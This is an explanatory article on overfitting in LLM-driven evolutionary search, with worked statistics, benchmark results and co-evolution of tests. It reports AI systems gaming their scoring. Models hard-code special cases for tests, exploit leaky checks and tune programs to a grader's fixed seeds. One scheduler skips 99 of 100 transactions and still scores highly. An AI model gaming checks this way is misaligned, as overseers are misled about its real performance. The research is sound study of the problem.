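# Overfitting to fixed test cases in evolutionary search, and co-evolving the tests

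## Evolutionary search, test cases, and why the best score misleads

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that find good designs by repeated trial, scoring and selection. A design can be almost anything a computer can run and grade, such as a program, a circuit, a formula or a robot controller. A search starts with a few designs, called candidates, makes altered copies of them, scores the copies on a set of test cases and keeps the best scorers for the next round. A test case is one input, scenario, problem instance or opponent. Only the test cases affect which candidates survive, so a search with a fixed set can end with a design that passes every one of them and fails on much else. This problem is called overfitting, as it is in machine learning. One remedy, which dates from 1990, is to co-evolve the tests by letting them vary and compete too, with scores that depend on the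 current candidates.

### The loop

Each round has three steps. Variation makes new candidates from old ones, either by changing a single parent (mutation) or by combining parts of several (crossover). Scoring runs the new candidates on the test cases and turns the results into a number. Selection keeps the high scorers as parents and drops most of the rest. No step requires understanding the task. Small lucky improvements accumulate because selection preserves them.

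In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain the idea with a puzzle about networks. The aim is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a four-sided loop. A simple search starts from a random network, adds or removes one line at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the score. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that they applied to 67 mathematical problems, varies computer programs that build or look for such objects, rather than the objects themselves. A large language model (LLM) is given some of the better programs so far and proposes edited versions. Separate code runs and scores each version, and the LLM then works from the high-scoring ones.

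Other LLM-driven systems follow the same plan. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes mutation as the model reading one parent program, reasoning about its algorithm and proposing an edit. In crossover, the model reads two or more parents and merges their ideas. The smallest version is the (1+1) loop, which holds one current best program, produces one challenger per round and keeps the better of the two. Gallego (2026) ran this loop with three commercial models in *Gaming Without an Attacker* to speed up GPU code.

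When a language model performs the variation step, it can overfit in a single attempt by writing a special case for one particular test, such as "if the size is 256, use this shortcut". The models in Gallego's runs wrote such special cases without being told to cheat. Random edits almost never produce one that works.

### Measured score and true performance

Write $r(c,x)=1$ if candidate $c$ passes test case $x$, and $r(c,x)=0$ if it fails. Suppose that the cases the candidate is meant to handle follow some distribution $D$. The candidate's true performance is its expected result over all of those cases, and its measured score is its average over the $n$ tests that the search happens to use:

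$$f(c)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[r(c,x)],\qquad \hat f(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(c,x_i).$$

The search ranks candidates by $\hat f$, but the user cares about $f$. Overfitting is a gain in $\hat f$ without an equal gain in $f$. *A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution* (2019) calls $\hat f$ subjective fitness (the value that the search's own evaluation routine returns) and $f$ objective fitness (the average over all possible test cases). Running all possible cases is feasible only in small artificial problems. In other problems, researchers have to estimate $f$ from held-out cases, which play no part in selection.

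For some tasks the distinction disappears. If the goal is one good network on 50 points, the finished network can be checked completely, and nobody will run it on anything else. Most of the mathematical searches by Georgiev and colleagues were like this. They also ran AlphaEvolve in what they call generalizer mode, where a program has to solve a problem for any size and is scored on a range of sizes. The scored sizes stand in for all the others, so a program can score well but fail on sizes that weren't tested.

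### The selection effect

Take one candidate with a true pass rate of $p$. Each test result is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so it has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent results divides the variance by $n$, and the measured pass rate therefore has a standard error of

$$e=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p=\tfrac12$ and 25 tests, $e$ is 0.1, or 2.5 tests. This is harmless for a single candidate because its score is right on average.

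If we score $N$ candidates with the same $p$ and keep the best, the winner differs from the others only in luck, because they are all equally good. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) relates this to auctions in which every bidder estimates the same value. The winning bid is the one with the largest error, a result economists call the winner's curse.

The size of the effect takes two lines to derive. Let $Z_1,\dots,Z_N$ be the candidates' errors in units of $e$, and treat them as standard normal variables. For any $t>0$,

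$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i Z_i]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t\max_i Z_i}\big]\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,tZ_i}\big]=N e^{t^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_i Z_i]\le \ln N/t+t/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln N}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. So the best of $N$ equally good candidates exceeds its true rate by up to about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard errors. (For pass rates far from one half the normal approximation gets worse, and $1/(2\sqrt n)$ is a safe replacement for $e$.)

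Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the bound is loose when $N$ is small. They give exact values for the expected maximum of 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. The table compares the expected maximum with the bound.

| Candidates, $N$ | Expected maximum error (in standard errors) | $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 |
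| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

If 10,000 independent candidates each truly pass half of all cases and are scored on 25 tests, a typical candidate passes 12 or 13. The bound allows the winner to pass about 23. The exact binomial calculation gives an expected 21.6, or 87%, and in slightly more than half of such searches some candidate passes 22 or more. The best score in the run's log would rise steadily from 50% to 87%, but on 25 new cases the winner would typically pass only 12 or 13. With 100 tests the best candidate scores about 69%, and with 400 about 60%. Quadrupling the tests halves the false gain, while cutting the number of candidates from 10,000 to 100 removes only about a third of it.

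In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same bound to decide how many times to repeat each measurement. Their search let an LLM edit the software around an AI agent, and they treated score differences below 0.035 as noise. With 10 to 30 candidates and one run each, luck alone could raise the winner's score by 0.05 to 0.06. Averaging four runs per candidate reduced this to between 0.025 and 0.030. Averaging reduces only run-to-run noise on the same tasks, and they set aside 72 other tasks to test whether the gains held elsewhere.

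Real candidates do differ in quality, and then selection does real work. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true differences. *Decision System Engineering* gives the winner's expected overestimate as

$$e\,\sqrt{1-\lambda}\;m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum from the table. Equally good candidates are the case $\lambda=0$. Suppose instead that the true pass rates of 10,000 candidates spread around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that each candidate faces 100 tests. The noise is then also about 5 points and $\lambda$ is one half. The winner measures roughly 77% and truly passes roughly 64%. The search has found a better candidate and has doubled the apparent size of the improvement.

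The other simplification is to treat the candidates' errors as independent. In an actual search, children resemble their parents and all candidates face the same tests, so their errors are correlated, and ten thousand near-copies are equivalent to far fewer than ten thousand independent draws. Hu and Tang split each candidate's error into a part shared by the whole generation and a part specific to that candidate. Only the second part can affect which candidate wins, and in their runs it made up 44 to 60% of the error variance.

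In Hu and Tang's experiments, models from the open Qwen family rewrote their own instructions, producing four rewrites per generation. The loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of items, and Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 held-out items. The final measured score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. However, more items did not always produce a better instruction. True gains grew with the selection set on a question-sorting task but not on school mathematics problems. Changing the tests can therefore make the score more accurate without producing a better candidate.

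### Why breeding from winners makes it worse

There is a reassuring guarantee for candidates that somebody fixes before looking at any test result. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state it for machine-learning contests. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that one candidate's measured score lies more than $\varepsilon$ from its true performance to $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. The union bound adds this chance up over all $N$ candidates:

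$$\Pr\big\{\,|\hat f(c)-f(c)|>\varepsilon\ \text{for some candidate } c\,\big\}\;\le\;2N e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving gives a margin that holds for every candidate at once, the winner included, with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 51 points with 25 tests, which is useless, and 25 points with 100 tests. A margin of 5 points requires about 2,600 tests. With a million candidates, it requires only about 3,500, because the number of tests needed grows with the logarithm of $N$. On this evidence, a few thousand fixed tests could safely screen a very large number of designs.

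Evolution violates the premise because the test results decide which first-generation candidates produce the second generation. Every later candidate therefore depends partly on these particular tests, and its results on them are no longer fresh draws around its true rate. A guarantee now has to cover every candidate that the search could have produced under any pattern of results. Gallego counts these candidates for the (1+1) loop. Each round reveals at least one bit, which is whether the challenger beat the incumbent. Those bits alone allow up to $2^k$ possible histories after $k$ rounds, each with its own candidate. Replacing $N$ with $2^k$ turns the logarithm into a multiple of $k$, so the margin grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ for a fixed list of $k$ candidates.

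Gallego works this out for a search of ten rounds on three test configurations (the actual searches ran for 10 to 15 rounds). The guaranteed margin at 95% confidence is 1.33 times the score's range, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing it to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations if the search receives single bits, or about 67,000 if it receives full-precision measurements.

The larger gap is so far only an upper limit, but Blum and Hardt show that a simple attack on a contest leaderboard can attain it. The attacker submits many random lists of yes/no labels, discards those that score worse than chance, and takes a majority vote of the rest. By luck, each remaining list matches slightly more than half of the hidden labels, and the vote combines these small advantages. The resulting gap is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ submissions.

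The attack is much like crossover. With 1,000 random lists and 4,000 labels, the best single list scores about 52.6%, while a majority vote of the lucky lists scores about 61% by a rough calculation. Both have an expected score of exactly 50% on new labels, so combining the lucky lists produces about four times the false gain of picking the luckiest one.

No attacker is needed, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated data points with 10,000 random attributes each and labeled them by coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. They put 10,000 points in a training set and another 10,000 in a holdout set. Following an ordinary procedure, they kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a threshold, then let the 500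 strongest vote. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets. The holdout set failed to expose the overfitting because they had already used it once, to screen attributes.

Both papers propose fixes that limit feedback. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training set with the same result on the holdout set. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they disagree, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by a fixed margin only a limited number of times, so there are few possible histories of published scores and the union bound works again. The error of the best published score is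 then at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ submissions.

It is less clear how far this carries over to evolutionary search. The Ladder is close to a (1+1) loop with a stricter rule for accepting challengers. Hu and Tang tested several stricter rules, including one that confirms each winner on a second half of the items, and none beat plain keep-if-better over whole runs. Repeated reuse also partly limits its own effect, because a current best that owes its place to luck is hard to displace by luck of the same size. With 16 items, Hu and Tang found that scores overstated the gains from changes accepted against such a current best by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 that the theory for fresh tests predicts. Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting in a real contest with 1,785 scored submissions and 3,600 public test items. The $\sqrt{k/n}$ rate describes how much overfitting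 the reuse of tests permits, and a particular search may overfit much less.

A simple precaution is to keep some cases out of the search. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) compares returning the program that was fastest on the training instances with choosing among the leading programs by their results on separate validation instances. Using validation instances gave better held-out results for every search strategy in the study and, for two problems, ruled out candidates that had fitted only the training instances. Because the validation instances are used to choose the program, an unbiased final figure requires a further set that played no part in the search or the choice.

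### Three causes of failure on new cases

A candidate that scores well and then disappoints may do so for any of three reasons, and they call for different cures. Let $s(c,x)$ be the verdict of the scoring program and $r(c,x)$ the verdict that a perfect judge would give. Let $D_{\text{sel}}$ be the source of the test cases and $D_{\text{use}}$ the source of the cases met in use. The gap between the measured score $\hat s(c)$ and real success in use then splits exactly:

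$$\hat s(c)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[r]=\underbrace{\hat s(c)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{sel}}[s]}_{\text{too few tests}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{sel}}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[s]}_{\text{distribution shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[r]}_{\text{flawed scoring}}.$$

The selection effect and adaptive reuse both describe overfitting caused by too few tests. Adding more cases from the same source reduces this overfitting, and testing on a fresh batch from that source reveals it.

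Distribution shift means that the cases used for selection differ in kind from those met later, so adding more cases of the original kind doesn't fix it. One of Gallego's tasks sorts numbers into buckets, a step in some cryptographic calculations. The tests spread the numbers evenly over the buckets, while the held-out case put most of them in a few. Two evolved programs ran 8.36 and 6.87 times as fast as the starting program on the tests, but only 1.18 and 1.02 times as fast on the held-out case. Their method for handling collisions worked well when the numbers were evenly spread but slowed down when many fell into the same bucket. Testing on more evenly distributed numbers would have confirmed the original speed-ups.

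Flaws in the scoring program are a separate problem, because a candidate can exploit them without doing the task on any case. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited leaky checks, for instance where the scoring code checked that a function was positive at separate points but the problem required it to be positive everywhere. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) gives a cruder example. The task was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square and maximise the sum of their radii, for which the best human result is 2.634. Searches with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and no check for cheating recorded scores above ten billion. When a second model reviewed each program, it rejected 29 of 352 in one condition. New test cases do not help if the same faulty code scores them, so the fix is a better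 scoring program or an independent check.

In practice, these causes occur together. In Gallego's study, 16 of the 53 programs that sped up the visible configurations failed to carry the gain over to a held-out one. Each search had only a handful of visible configurations, and the held-out one differed from them by design in size, parameters or data, so the 30% failure rate reflects both small samples and distribution shift. In two of the 16 cases, the program was not at fault, because the hardware was already at its limit on the held-out configuration and no speed-up was possible. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gaps between public and private test scores in four current systems.

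### Letting the tests change

Drawing new random tests every round is a reasonable baseline because it would stop candidates from accumulating lucky results on old ones, though the final gain did not rise in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. Random tests are also poor at finding rare faults. A program that fails one case in a thousand will pass 100 random tests about 90% of the time, and selection cannot act on a fault that never shows. Co-evolution instead uses the same budget to search for tests that are useful against the current candidates. *Test-Based Coevolution* (2017), an encyclopedia entry, defines such a system as one that develops solutions and challenging tests for them simultaneously.

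The generic loop looks like this:

```
candidates ← initial designs
tests      ← initial test cases
archive    ← empty

repeat until the budget runs out:
    for each candidate c, and each test t in tests or archive:
        result[c, t] ← outcome of running c on t

    for each candidate c:
        score[c] ← average of result[c, t] over the tests
    for each test t in tests:
        value[t] ← reward for t, given the current candidates

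    archive    ← archive + any tests worth keeping
    candidates ← high scorers + altered copies of them
    tests      ← high-value tests + altered copies of them

choose a final candidate on validation cases
estimate its true performance on held-out cases
```

The results form a grid with a row for each candidate and a column for each test. A candidate's score is the average of its row, and a test's score is some other calculation on its column. Some searches also keep an archive of past tests and continue to use them. Without an archive, a search can start cycling, where candidates return to old strategies because the tests that exposed their weaknesses are no longer in use. Averaging is also a design choice. *RAISE* (2026), which evolves problem-solving rules against a growing set of adversarial instances, aims to improve worst-case performance but scores each rule by its mean, because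 scoring by the single worst instance made selection unstable.

When tests co-evolve with candidates, scores measured at different times are no longer comparable. A candidate's score can rise because the candidate improved or because the tests became easier, and it can fall while the candidate improves. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) attributes this difficulty to fitness depending on which opponents a candidate meets, and when. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a standard handbook chapter, describes the lack of an explicit yardstick as the field's particular challenge. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) traces the known failures of co-evolution to one uncertainty, whether progress in the measured score implies progress in true performance. When a problem is small enough to run every case, researchers can check this directly, as *A comparison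 of evaluation methods in coevolution* does by computing the correlation between measured score and true performance in each generation.

Tests that survive because they are hard are also no longer a random sample of the cases that arise in use. The average score on them usually understates true performance, whereas the score on a fixed set overstates it. Neither Hoeffding's inequality nor the standard-error formula applies to this average, which is why the last line of the loop uses held-out cases that never evolved. The selection effect also applies to the tests, since a test that looks valuable against twenty current candidates may owe some of its rank to chance.

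Almost everything else depends on how the search rewards a test. The simplest method is to reward a test for defeating candidates, as *RAISE* does when it looks for instances on which the current rules perform badly. A search can instead reward a test for separating candidates, so that some pass and others fail. This guards against disengagement, in which the search stalls because every candidate passes or every candidate fails. If the candidates are competing models of a physical or hidden system, the search can reward a test for making them disagree, because running that test on the real system must then prove at least some of them wrong. If a full evaluation is slow, the search can reward a small set of tests for predicting the score a candidate would get on the full set.

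## Coding agents: scores on visible cases against scores on hidden ones

The gap between measured score and true performance is easiest to see in searches where a language model rewrites programs, because many programming benchmarks include a second set of test cases that the search never uses.

### Contest programs on private tests

*ALE-Bench* (2025) collects problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, a programming competition where finding a perfect answer is infeasible and the best-scoring program wins. Each problem has public tests, which give feedback during development, and private tests, which decide the final result.

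Pelleriti and colleagues ran four open frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) on ten of these problems. Each run lasted 100 rounds and selected programs by their public score. Afterwards, they used the private tests to score the programs that had set a new public best during the run. This produced results for 30 run-problem pairs.

The private results are in rating points, converted from a program's rank among the human contestants. About 1,600 points separate a beginner from a strong competitor. A program that improves slightly without overtaking anyone keeps the same rating.

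Each pair was classified by comparing the starting program with the program that had the best public score at the end. A pair counts as "aligned" if both the public and private scores improved, and as overfitting if the public score improved but the private rating fell. Overfitting is "mild" for a loss of up to 200 points and "severe" for a larger one. The remaining pairs showed no private change.

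| Framework | Pairs scored | Aligned | No private change | Mild overfitting | Severe overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

In their summary, two of the four frameworks overfit on at least 30% of their problems. Their counts actually put three above that line: EvoX with 3 of 8, OpenEvolve with 3 of 9 and ShinkaEvolve with 2 of 6. (Their list of individual results also has 35 entries instead of 30, but it contains the same nine losses.)

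The 30% figure depends heavily on the definition of overfitting. It sets no minimum loss, and EvoX's three cases are losses of 1, 3 and 45 points, which could easily be noise. It also excludes the twelve pairs with no private change, although a public gain without a private gain is overfitting in the usual sense. Some of these programs may have improved without overtaking anyone, though. The count would be 3 pairs in 30 if it included only severe losses, and 21 if it included every pair without a private gain.

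The largest losses are hard to dismiss as noise. GEPA lost 489 points on the problem ahc027, and OpenEvolve lost 1,995 on ahc046. On ahc024, ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 points on the private cases despite gaining on the public ones, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606. Losses this large suggest that programs timed out or gave invalid answers on some private cases, but Pelleriti and colleagues don't trace the cause.

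They conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the framework. On ahc027, for example, three of the four frameworks lost points. The table shows that a higher public score is weak evidence of a better program, but with only six to nine pairs per framework, it can't show which framework generalizes best.

This happened after a short chain of edits, with the final program on the contest problems typically only four generations away from the starting one. Contests of this kind normally draw public and private tests from the same random generator, so the likely cause is too few public tests rather than distribution shift.

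### Letting the agent read the scoring code

The frameworks had only limited access to the contest's scoring program. Many coding agents have much more access, because they can open the folder that contains the scoring code. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They compared their own system, EvoTrias, with an existing one, CORAL, using either one or four agents for CORAL. They ran each of the three set-ups three times with the scoring code visible and three times with it hidden.

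In the visible condition, the prompts pointed the agents to the scoring code and encouraged them to read it. In the hidden condition, the prompts told them not to read it, and a software layer blocked them from opening the files. The agents still had a description of the objective and received a score for each program they submitted.

The task was to write a filter that removes noise from a signal. The scoring code ran each filter on five fixed signals, one from each of five families (such as a step, a random walk or a tone of changing pitch), and combined measures such as smoothness and tracking error into a score. After the search, the researchers scored each run's final program once on two new sets. The first had 25 new signals from the same five families, and the second had 20 signals from ten families, with different kinds of noise and different filter window sizes.

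| System | Scoring code | Original signals | New signals, same families | New kinds of signal and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Visible | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | Hidden | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Visible | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | Hidden | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Visible | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Hidden | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |
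| Average advantage of visible code | | 0.093 | 0.052 | 0.009 |

Access to the code raised the original score by 0.093 on average, but the advantage fell to 0.009 on new kinds of signal and noise. The middle column helps separate the causes. The advantage shrank by about 0.041 when the signals were new but of the same kind, which points to too few tests. It shrank by another 0.043 when the kinds of signal and noise changed, which is distribution shift. Both conditions faced the same signals, so differences in difficulty between the sets should mostly cancel.

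For example, a CORAL agent with access to the code wrote a filter that guesses which of the five families a signal belongs to and then applies a procedure tuned for that family. The agent noted in a comment that the program was tuned against the "grader's fixed seeds". The program applies only a crude filter to signals shorter than 500 samples, because all the original test signals had at least 500. It scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on the new kinds. Ai and colleagues contrast it with an EvoTrias program written without access to the code, which estimates the noise level and the right amount of smoothing from each signal. That program scored 0.719 on the original signals and 0.730 on the new kinds.

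The CORAL program also sets its last output value equal to the last input value, which removes a penalty for lagging behind the signal. This trick doesn't depend on the five signals, and the new sets used the same scoring formula, so it would work there too. Some of the advantage that remained on new signals may come from tricks like this.

In the hidden condition, where the agents saw only scores, EvoTrias submitted up to 50 programs per run, all scored on the same five signals. Its programs did as well on new signals as on the original ones, so reusing the tests caused no visible overfitting. However, 50 submissions is a short search, and each signal contains hundreds of samples, so five signals give far more information than five pass/fail tests. The contest results also show that hiding the scoring code isn't always enough to prevent overfitting.

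Ai and colleagues also say that visible code reduced performance on new kinds of signal for two of the three systems. The evidence for this is thin, because both losses are 0.020, while EvoTrias's average with hidden code differed by 0.027 between this experiment (0.733) and another set of three runs (0.760). One-agent CORAL kept a gain of 0.066, so reading the code may have taught it something useful about the task. The experiment can't separate the benefit of knowing the exact scoring formula from the harm of knowing the exact signals, but a third condition with the formula visible and the signals hidden would have.

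They repeated the comparison on packing 26 circles into a square, where the single test case is the entire task. Access to the code changed the score by less than 1%.

Sometimes the test cases can't be hidden because they are the only specification. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) studies one such task, reconstructing a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Models often wrote longer and longer programs that matched every visible example but failed on held-out data, especially on arithmetic tasks. AlphaEvolve stopped early without solving the problem on 17.4% of tasks, compared with 3.5% for DIO-Agent, the system the study proposes. DIO-Agent still copied 14% of the examples in its prompts directly into its programs, and AlphaEvolve copied more.

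### Cases that the score leaves out

A search can also go wrong when it has many tests but they are all of one kind. Georgiev and colleagues give an example from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a problem that asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on an $n\times n$ grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. An easy construction uses $2n-2$ tiles. When $n$ is a perfect square, the minimum is $n+2\sqrt{n}-3$, so a grid of side 2025 needs only 2,112 tiles, compared with 4,048 in the easy construction.

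AlphaEvolve was prompted for a construction that works for every $n$, but the scoring code tested only perfect squares. It found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. When Georgiev and colleagues ran one of them on every $n$, it was optimal for some of the other values and worse for the rest. The best construction for perfect squares differs slightly from the best general one, and the score did not favor the general one. Testing more perfect squares wouldn't have exposed the problem, but testing a few other values of $n$ would have.

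Programs can also overfit to details that have no mathematical meaning. In many network problems, the numbering of the points is arbitrary. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) warns that scoring programs on only one numbering of each network encourages them to overfit to it. Scoring each program on several random renumberings would be an easy way to catch this.

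The missing cases are easy to name in both examples, but they are harder to name when the task is messy and the scores are noisy. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. These probes flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from a standard design called an attention probe and tried about 2,500 alternatives.

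The weighted error on test data fell from 3.53% for the standard design to 2.53% for the final one, a clear improvement but a smaller one than the scores during the search had suggested. Kramár and colleagues attribute part of the gap to noise. A probe's quality depends on the random values its training starts from, and they think much of the early progress came from lucky starts. They reduced the problem by training each design several times before scoring it.

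The average does not show how much the results varied by type of request. The standard probe missed 88% of attacks buried in very long prompts, and the evolved probe missed 5%. But the evolved probe missed 11.3% of known jailbreaks, which are prompts reworded to get past safeguards, compared with 2.4% for the standard probe. The search's score included long prompts but not jailbreaks.

The largest gain, on long prompts, also calls for some caution. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues disclose that the search's feedback included some long-prompt data that the rest of the study used only for evaluation. They doubt that this distorted the results much, because the same design also did well with a different language model and different data.

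### What the simple defenses can do

Hiding the scoring code stops an agent from copying test cases into its program or tuning a procedure to each one, but selection can still favor programs that happen to suit those cases, and any gaps in the test set remain. It also deprives an honest programmer of any useful information in the code. A sensible compromise is to publish the scoring rule and a few sample cases but keep the cases used for selection private.

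Held-out cases measure overfitting but don't prevent it, because the search never receives their results. Their usefulness depends on where they come from. Testing on new signals from the same five families would have missed about half of the lost advantage in the filtering experiment, and testing on a held-out set of perfect squares would have missed the tiling failure completely.

Neither defense deals with a faulty scoring program. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three search methods 40 times each on several tasks, with 200 rounds per run. One task was to order 100 database transactions to finish as quickly as possible. The scoring code checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all of them appeared. The highest-scoring program from a method called AdaEvolve scheduled one transaction per workload, skipped the other 99 and scored 21,277.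 The best program that scheduled every transaction scored 4,386.

The benchmark draws a new random workload for each evaluation, but the trick works on all of them. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found it, so a study with three runs would have had about a 15% chance of seeing it. Those two runs also distorted the comparison between the three methods. AdaEvolve had the highest average score per run, at 4,766. If both runs scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged roughly 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

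Reading the winning programs is often the quickest way to find such tricks, but a picture of their output can also reveal them. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to a problem in algebraic geometry. Visual displays of the results helped show that some perfect scores came from weak tests or faulty scoring.

The alternative is a larger and more varied test set, but this can be expensive. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that identify a hidden mathematical function by asking questions about it. They scored each program on about 100 functions to avoid overfitting and to exclude programs that could identify only one type. This required hundreds of language-model calls per program, so they could afford only a very cheap model to answer the questions. The programs then evolved questions that got the model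 to reveal the function. Restricting its answers to "yes" or "no" stopped the leak, but the model still often answered incorrectly, which made the scores less reliable.

### How a held-out set wears out

Once results on a held-out set influence which program is chosen, the selection effect applies to that set too. For example, Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starts and used separate validation data to choose one probe. For one design, the chosen probe had a test loss of 0.025, while the lowest test loss among the 100 was 0.019. Reporting 0.019 would have meant using the test data to choose the probe, which would have made the design look better.

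Some published work makes the mistake of tuning on the test set. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) audits the released code of systems that detect computer intrusions. Two of them, Orthrus and Velox, score every saved version of their model on the test set and keep the best result. Another, MAGIC, uses the test results to set its alarm threshold.

Held-out data can also influence the search less directly. Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking measures that the search doesn't optimize. Their routine was to run a small search, look at the held-out results, work out why they lagged behind the optimized score, change the set-up and run a larger search. This is good engineering and it found real faults, but each round passes information from the held-out data to the search through the researchers' decisions. After enough rounds, the set-up is partly fitted to that data, even if no program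 was selected on it.

Private contest tests can also gradually become selection tests across a whole field, if many teams compare versions of their frameworks on them and publish the versions that do best. Private data may also become public. *GRAFT* (2026) describes a benchmark for models of brain activity that kept its test answers on a private server until January 2026. Its organizers then stopped taking submissions and released data for local evaluation, warning that this raises the risk of overfitting to the test set.

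The remedy is to save one set of cases for the final score and replace it once repeated use makes it unreliable. Ai and colleagues did the first part by scoring each final program on the new signals only once. If the final check reveals a fault, then to fix it researchers have to add cases like the failed ones to the search, and they need new held-out cases to find out whether the fix worked.

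## Sorting networks: test cases that evolve to find faults

A search can also find the failing cases itself, as Hillis showed in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990). He kept a second population, made of test cases, and bred the ones that the current designs failed. His designs were sorting networks, which have a complete test, so anyone can compute a network's true performance exactly.

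### How to test a sorting network

A sorting network puts a fixed number of values in order using a fixed list of comparisons. Each value travels along a line. A comparator joins two lines and swaps their values if the larger one is on the lower-numbered line. Because the list of comparators doesn't depend on the data, these networks are easy to build into hardware and to run in parallel. Designers try to sort every input with as few comparators as possible.

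Sixteen different values can arrive in about 21 trillion orders, far too many to try on every candidate. But a network that sorts every input made only of zeros and ones will sort every other input too (the zero-one principle), so $2^{16}$, or 65,536, tests are enough.

To prove this, suppose that a network fails to sort some list of numbers and leaves a value $a$ ahead of a smaller value $b$. Replace $a$ and everything larger with 1, and everything smaller than $a$ with 0. This relabeling never reverses the order of two values, so each comparator still puts the smaller value on the lower-numbered line, and ties make no difference. The new output is therefore the old output relabeled, with a 1 ahead of a 0. So a network that fails on any input also fails on at least one binary input.

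The comparators (1,2), (3,4), (1,3), (2,4), (2,3) sort any four values, and *Asynchronous Evolution of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2023) gives this network as the smallest possible for four lines. The first two comparators order the values within each pair of lines. The next two bring the smallest value to line 1 and the largest to line 4, and the last orders the middle two.

If we remove the last comparator, the network still sorts 12 of the 16 binary inputs. It fails on the four that have exactly one 1 in each pair. For example, 1010 becomes 0101 after the first two comparators, and the next two change nothing. If we remove (1,2) instead, the network fails on fewer inputs, and they are different ones.

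| Network | Binary inputs it fails on | Chance that five random tests miss the fault |
|---|---|---|
| All five comparators | None | No fault to find |
| Without (2,3) | 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 | $0.75^5$, about 24% |
| Without (1,2) | 1000, 1011 | $0.875^5$, about 51% |

Suppose a search scores networks on five random tests and breaks ties in favor of the shorter network. About a quarter of the time, all five tests will miss the fault in the network without (2,3), and that network will beat the correct one. If the tests never change, it will keep winning, with a measured score of 100% and a true performance of 75%.

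The two faulty networks have no failing input in common, so a test that exposes one cannot expose the other. Five of the sixteen inputs cannot expose a fault in any network of this kind, because they are already sorted and no comparator will change them.

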